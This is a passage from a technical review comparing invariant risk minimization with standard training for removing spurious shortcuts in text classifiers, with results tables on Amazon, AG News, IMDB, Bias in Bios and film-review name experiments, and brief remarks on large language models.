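- **Label-generated feature.** The label determines the shortcut. The researchers inserted a neutral word assigned to each class, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. They flipped 20% of the training labels first, so the inserted word followed the noisy label.
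- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports that variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always at test time.
- **Selection bias.** The researchers inserted nothing, but selected texts in which an existing feature usually matched the label. For example, most romance descriptions were long and most thriller descriptions short. The feature matched in 70% and 90% of the training texts and in none of the test texts.

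They applied each to three tasks: judging whether Amazon book reviews are helpful, sorting AG News articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their IMDB descriptions. A frozen DistilBERT turned each text into 768 numbers, and ERM and IRMv1 trained only a linear layer on top. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on validation texts that still contain the training shortcut.

| Shortcut | Corpus | In-distribution, ERM | In-distribution, IRM | Reversed test, ERM | Reversed test, IRM |
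|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| | AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| | IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| | AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| | IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| | AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
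| | IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM was more accurate in all nine tests with the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and less accurate in-distribution, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. It sometimes still relied partly on the shortcut. On Amazon with the label-generated word, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 67.2% when the word's relation to the label was reversed, whereas a model that ignored the word would not have lost accuracy.

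The confounding results are less secure than the others. The researchers tried four penalty weights at several noise levels, averaged accuracy on reversed data over different shortcut strengths, and chose $\lambda = 100$ on that basis. In that search, ERM beat IRM in every confounding setting. On Amazon with 20% label noise, for example, ERM scored 75.2% and the best IRM model scored 72.3%. IRM's advantage under confounding therefore depends on the strength of the shortcut. For the other two mechanisms, IRM beat ERM at all four penalty weights when label noise was at least 10%.

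The design also met two conditions that IRM needs. Under confounding, only the reliability of the inserted word varied, while the hidden variable's effect on the label stayed fixed. Class frequencies were equal in every environment. Equal frequencies matter most for film descriptions, where the genre shapes the text, because if thrillers were more common in one environment than in another, the best prediction for the same description would differ between them.

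### Varying the environment gap and the label noise

Grunenwald and colleagues next varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the training environments, keeping its average at 85% for the label-generated and selected features. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. A small gap often helped, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened, as Choe and colleagues had found on images. For confounding, the paper gives gaps of up to 0.18 around an average error rate of 0.05. A symmetric gap above 0.10 would require a negative error rate, so the description of that sweep must contain a mistake.

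They also varied the label noise, which weakens the link between the text's meaning and the label but leaves the shortcut as strong as before. The search over penalty weights gives these accuracies on reversed data for $\lambda = 100$:

| Shortcut | Corpus | ERM, no noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, no noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 41.2% | 6.1% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
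| | AG News | 80.7% | 30.9% | 73.3% | 80.5% |
| | IMDB | 51.6% | 7.5% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 55.5% | 27.3% | 71.1% | 67.3% |
| | AG News | 75.4% | 36.6% | 83.1% | 77.9% |
| | IMDB | 54.2% | 12.6% | 70.7% | 68.5% |

IRM's performance changed little as the noise increased, while ERM's fell sharply. Much of IRM's lead in the main experiment therefore comes from noise the researchers added. Without noise, ERM beat IRM by seven points on AG News with the label-generated word.

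### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

The next test used a shortcut that already existed in the text, the person's gender, which the model could infer from names and pronouns. Grunenwald and colleagues trained models to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. They selected biographies so that the person had the profession's typical gender 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never at test time. They also flipped 25% of the training labels and raised $\lambda$ to 1,000.

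Across ten pairs of professions, mean OOD accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The average gain was 43.9 points for the five pairs whose biographies were most alike and 26.9 points for the five pairs whose biographies were least alike. When two professions have similar vocabularies, gender is a more useful clue, so ERM relies on it more.

The average covers large differences between pairs of occupations. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2 over three seeds.

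In the second test, the shortcut had a meaning of its own. In 5% of film reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, usually in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. DistilBERT may already associate these names with good or bad films. The table shows accuracy on unchanged reviews, on reviews with a matching name and on reviews with a misleading name, along with the pooled OOD accuracy:

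| Method | Unchanged | Matching name | Misleading name | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.759 | 0.870 | 0.574 | 0.739 |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.671 | 0.704 |

The strong penalty greatly reduced the effect of the name but lowered pooled accuracy. Pooled accuracy understates the benefit because ERM gains from using the name in cases where the name is right. A weaker penalty, $\lambda = 10$, raised pooled accuracy slightly to 0.745, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

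At $\lambda = 100$, accuracy fell by an average of only 4.9 points because two opposite effects partly cancelled. Putting Morgan Freeman in a negative review lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler in a positive one raised it by 5.1. This penalty, the strongest, had begun to reverse one of the associations, not just remove it. Ignoring the signs, the average effect is about 10 points, compared with about 6 at $\lambda = 75$, where pooled accuracy is also higher, at 0.726.

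The right penalty also depended on how common the shortcut was. With names in 25% of reviews, $\lambda = 50$ cut the average accuracy loss from 29.1 points to 11.5 and raised pooled accuracy from 0.717 to 0.728.

### Why the results differ so much

Dranker and colleagues built their environments for natural language inference around the shortcut, with strengths of 70% and 90%. Two of the three designs in the later study by Grunenwald and colleagues use the same values. Grunenwald and colleagues mistakenly say that the earlier study used MNLI's genres, and they attribute its weak results to natural environments. Both studies also tested on examples where the shortcut was always wrong. This full reversal makes large gains possible, but it cannot explain why only the later study found them.

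The environments differed in how they exposed the shortcut. An inserted word appears throughout the text and has a known link to the label. In the natural-language-inference data, a biased model had to guess which examples contained the shortcut, and only about half of the examples in the word-overlap experiment counted as biased. The penalty therefore received a weaker and less accurate signal from these data.

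Label noise is probably just as important. In Dranker and colleagues' letter task, which had about 25% label noise, IRM won by 100 points. In their experiments on real sentences, which had no added noise, it led by only a few points. The AG News experiments, which varied the noise within a single study, show the same dependence.

The frozen encoder also helps IRM. A large network can make the penalty vanish by memorising the training labels, but a linear layer with 768 weights cannot memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels. Fine-tuning all of BERT brings that risk back. The two studies also chose settings differently. Dranker and colleagues chose theirs using only validation data that resembled the training environments.

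IRM's results are worse still in natural environments. *WILDS* (2020) trained DistilBERT on Amazon reviews and tested it on new reviewers. Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8% with ERM and 52.4% with IRM. On a code-completion task, ERM scored 67.9% and IRM scored 64.3%. The exception was a task on online comments, where IRM led by ten points, but the paper attributes this to its IRM code sampling the minority group more often. Nobody chose these environments to expose a particular shortcut, so the IRM penalty may have had little to correct.

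Fine-tuning all of DistilBERT on Grunenwald and colleagues' environments, with and without label noise, would show how much of their gain depends on the frozen encoder. This would be a fair test of practical use only if $\lambda$ were chosen without reversed data.

### Large language models

The biggest untested case is full fine-tuning of a large language model to remove a shortcut. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) argue that IRM's constraints are hard to scale to billions of parameters. They instead rewrote reasoning problems as mathematics, medicine, law and science problems with the same logic, and weakened updates to weights whose gradients differed between the versions. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one benchmark from 65.1% to 79.4%. Their method is a smoother form of AND-mask, so the result is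 stronger evidence for constructed environments than for IRMv1. They also trained only a small set of added weights rather than the whole model.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the IRMv1 penalty can be computed for models with seven and eight billion parameters, although on the larger one it increased training time from 15 minutes to 118. The paper uses the penalty to try to stop deleted knowledge from returning when someone later fine-tunes the model. The version it recommends computes the penalty on a single dataset, so it does not test whether the penalty can find a shortcut by comparing environments.
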